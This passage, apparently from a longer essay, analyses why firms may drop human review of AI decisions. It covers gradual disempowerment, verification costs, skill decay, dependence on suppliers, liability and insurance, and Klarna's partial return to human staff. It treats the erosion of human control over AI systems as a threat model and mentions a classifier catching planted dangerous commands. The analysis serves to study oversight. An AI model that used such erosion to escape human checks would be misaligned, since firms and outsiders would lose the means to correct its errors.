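Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over the economy even if no AI system tries to seize it. In their view, the economy serves people fairly well largely because it needs them as workers and customers.

According to this argument, once AI systems make better and faster decisions than people about investments, supplies and the use of resources, a firm that insists on strict human oversight becomes slower and more expensive than its rivals. AI is also easier to expand, since copying a trained system costs only the computing power, while a new expert needs years of training. Investors therefore favour firms that depend less on people. Employing people also brings payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules, which have few equivalents for AI systems. Firms and workers expect the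 change and stop investing in human skills before AI can fully replace those skills, which leaves firms with less choice later. Firms that resist eventually lose out to those that don't, so any one manager's preference matters little.

Competition puts much more pressure on firms to give up case-by-case approval than to give up a moderate amount of extra review. The 2,000 extra reviews would cost the consumer lender a net $3,200 a month, or 32 cents for each of its 10,000 loans. Reviewing all 9,200 cleared loans, which contain about 92 errors, would cost it a net $44,160 a month, or about $4.42 for each of the 10,000 loans.

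Waiting for a review can cost a firm more than the review itself. In interactive sessions at Anthropic, agents spent most of their time waiting for a person, so a software firm could gain far more by removing approvals than a lender that saves 32 cents a loan.

The argument also assumes uninterrupted technological progress. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they share this assumption. It has held up well so far. It is less certain that firms with better AI will give up control, because customers may pay more for a service that fails less often.

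### When checking becomes the scarce resource

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give a different reason to expect too little oversight. They argue that as AI makes work cheap to produce, the human capacity to verify it becomes the scarce resource. In their model, a firm automates a task when doing so costs less than a worker's wage, w. It verifies the result only if this costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to spend on checking. The cost of verifying is

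w × t / S,

where t is how long it takes to learn whether the work was good and S is the checkers' experience. More computing power makes automation cheaper, but it doesn't reduce the cost of human checking unless it also shortens the wait or helps people learn. A growing number of tasks therefore become cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Lending is a likely example because defaults are slow to appear.

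Automation can also reduce experience, S. Experience grows with the time people spend on routine work and simulated practice, and fades at a constant rate. In the long run, it settles at the total time spent on both divided by that rate. If automation removes 80 percent of routine work and nobody does simulated practice instead, experience eventually falls by 80 percent and verification costs five times as much. The consumer lender's $8 review would then cost $40, and its threshold would rise from 2.5 to 12.5 percent.

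Catalini and colleagues describe a "missing junior loop", in which junior staff no longer do the work that would have made them experts. They cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated where AI mostly replaces work instead of assisting with it. This fits the theory, but the study didn't measure how well people check an AI's work.

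A firm that foresees the shortage may still do little about it. It pays the full cost of training an officer, who may then leave for a rival. Catalini and colleagues add that verification produces tools, precedents and safety knowledge that also benefit other firms. In their model, a firm puts less effort into verification as it bears a smaller share of the damage, and both fall towards zero together.

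The model's most doubtful claim is that AI is a poor substitute for human checkers. Catalini and colleagues assume that using AI to check AI makes hidden errors much worse, because the checker shares the blind spots of the system it checks. Shared blind spots are a real problem, but Anthropic's classifier stopped far more of the planted dangerous commands than human testers did. Human checking is more likely to be the bottleneck where results arrive slowly or where a decision depends on facts outside the system's records. In the model, experts' corrections also become training data that make their own work easier to automate. This threatens the experts' jobs, but it could also make familiar errors easier to catch.

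### What could keep people involved

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace set by human and organisational change. A bank that wants to automate lending has to rewrite procedures, satisfy auditors and decide who is responsible for losses, and somebody may object at each step. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between how well AI performs on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended tasks. When they had leading agents produce research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. If the gap persists, firms will still need people for the open-ended work.

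Two of the three, Narayanan and Kapoor, had made a related prediction in April 2025. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* predicted that controlling AI would make up a growing share of people's jobs. The rise in "meta-work" among Anthropic's employees is consistent with this. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their view that safety concerns will make people slow to adopt advanced AI. The standing permissions that many Claude Code users wrote for themselves support that objection, but one programmer can change a setting much faster than a bank can change how it lends. Even so, moving slowly only delays an organisation's loss of control unless it uses the time to build better controls than approvals. Kapoor and colleagues themselves say institutions need serious reform.

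**Liability** makes the firm pay for harm to others. If the law required the lender to cover the $600 that outsiders lose from each error, but only half of them claimed successfully, an error would cost the lender $700 on average. The lender's threshold would fall from 2.5 to about 1.4 percent, much closer to society's 1 percent. However, a firm can't pay more than it owns. If a faulty data feed made all 9,200 unreviewed decisions wrong, the total harm would be $9.2 million, and a lender with $2 million in assets would bear at most 22 percent of it.

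Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that market pressure reinforces liability when a product harms its buyers, because they can go elsewhere, but is much weaker when the victims are strangers. A passenger stranded by a Waymo car can order a different taxi next time, but the patient whose ambulance a Waymo car delayed had no such choice.

**Insurance** can make firms more careful or less. A policy that covered all of the lender's losses for a fixed premium would leave the lender no financial reason to review anything. Lower premiums for lenders that could prove a high catch rate would give them a reason to measure and improve it. Insurers can also inspect firms, refuse to cover them or make them bear part of each loss. Trout reports that insurers have sometimes reduced harm in these ways, but have also underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged box-ticking.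 Trout recommends requiring the companies that develop the most advanced AI to insure against catastrophes with a specialised insurer. Trout works for a company that insures AI. The company did not fund the research but would probably benefit from such a rule.

**Reputation** has a more uneven effect. When a Waymo car allegedly ran over a San Francisco cat called KitKat, Semafor argued that the cars' great advantage over human drivers was "not even remotely good enough" for the public. Yet Waymo's fleet kept growing despite the bad publicity. Harm also has to be noticed before it can damage a firm's reputation. A wrongly refused borrower usually doesn't know the system made a mistake, so the lender's reputation doesn't suffer.

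The clearest evidence that costly failures change firms' behaviour comes from cases where the firm bore the loss. Catalini and colleagues list Zillow's home-buying losses as an early example of hidden risk from automation, but Zillow's own shareholders bore much of the loss, and the company closed the business soon after discovering it. They also list the Texas power failure of 2021, which is a better warning about harm to outsiders because a market designed around short-term price efficiency had not paid for resilience. VentureBeat's survey also suggests that firms became more cautious about unreviewed changes in August 2026, although it can't show that failures caused this.

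### Why lost control is hard to regain

A firm may decide to restore human oversight and find that nobody can do the work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) makes much the same point as Bainbridge, that the skill needed for oversight fades without practice. The model of experience in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* shows why that skill takes so long to rebuild. If experience fades at a rate of 20 percent a year and a bank stops all practice for three years, its officers' experience falls to 55 percent of its original level. Three years of full practice then bring it back only to about 75 percent. If the officers have left, the bank has to recruit from a profession that fewer people have entered, because others also expected AI to take it over.

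A firm that rents its model also depends on when the supplier decides to change it, as with Cursor's frequent releases and the new default in Claude Code. Even an improvement can disrupt a customer that has adjusted to the old behaviour.

The supplier's incentives may differ from the customer's. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model of developers racing towards more advanced AI. A bank could test each new version, send some cases to a second supplier and pay its main supplier to keep an old version available. These precautions cost money every year, even when nothing goes wrong, so a bank under pressure to cut costs may drop them.

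The loss of staff and dependence on a supplier make each other worse. A bank without experienced loan officers is less able to tell when a new version of the system is bad, and it can't process loans by hand while it looks for another supplier. If rebuilding a lending team would cost the bank $2 million, the supplier could raise its fees by almost that much in total before the bank would save money by leaving.

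### What Klarna's return to people took

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known firm to have partly reversed course. Its headcount had fallen from 3,800 to 2,000 by 2024, according to Gizmodo, mostly because it did not replace people who left. In its first month, an assistant built on OpenAI's technology handled 2.3 million customer conversations, about two thirds of the total. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 agents.

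In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given cost too much weight and service had suffered. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Klarna had paused hiring for more than a year. It was now testing a group of remote workers who could log in when needed, and Siemiatkowski promised that customers could always reach a person. Tech.co's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* says the company hoped to recruit students, people in rural areas and dedicated Klarna users.

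This was a smaller reversal than many headlines suggested. Klarna had never stopped using people, and it gave the AI more work even as it made human help easier to get. It still outsourced work to a few thousand human agents, whom it hoped to replace with the new workers. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was "very much still AI-first" and would not replace other employees who left. By early 2026, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, the AI was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents, about a fifth more than at the start.

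Klarna's new workers also oversee the AI differently from a loan officer, because customers decide which cases to escalate to them. This works well for customer service because people know when an answer hasn't helped them. Dissatisfied customers can also leave, and an analyst quoted by Customer Experience Dive warned that frustrating them can harm a firm's finances and reputation.

Klarna could recover fairly easily because it could recruit people who already used its product, and answering routine questions takes less training than judging credit. Upstart could correct its overreacting lending models because it had engineers who could recalibrate them. Zillow left the home-buying business. A bank that rented its scoring model and had dismissed its loan officers years earlier would lack a ready supply of replacements and the access needed to recalibrate the model, and it could hardly stop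 lending the way Zillow stopped buying homes.

### How to tell which view is right

A fall in the share of decisions that people review fits both views, because a better system needs less review even if the firm faces no competition.

| Observation | If competition drives people out | If firms have enough reason to keep control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rivals with equally good systems | Those that review more lose business | They keep their business, or gain when others fail |
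| The years after a costly failure | Checks return, then disappear again | The firm keeps the new checks |
| Training | Firms cut junior jobs and practice | Firms pay to keep reviewers skilled |
| Rented models | Firms accept updates untested | Firms pay for testing and a fallback |
| Harm to outsiders | Firms review less where outsiders pay | Firms review such cases too |

Klarna does not fit neatly in either column, because it kept the promise of human help central to its plans while its AI took on more work. The case also provides little evidence about harm to outsiders, because poor service mostly hurt Klarna's own customers.

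A change in liability law would be a sharper test. Suppose lenders in one state had to pay for the harm their errors caused to others, while similar lenders in a neighbouring state did not. If the first group then reviewed more loans and caught more planted errors, they had previously lacked a reason to check. If they tried to hire reviewers but could find only people who missed most of the errors, the shortage that Catalini and colleagues predict would be the more serious problem. If they improved their checks but lost most of their customers to lenders from the neighbouring state, that would be strong evidence for the argument about competition.
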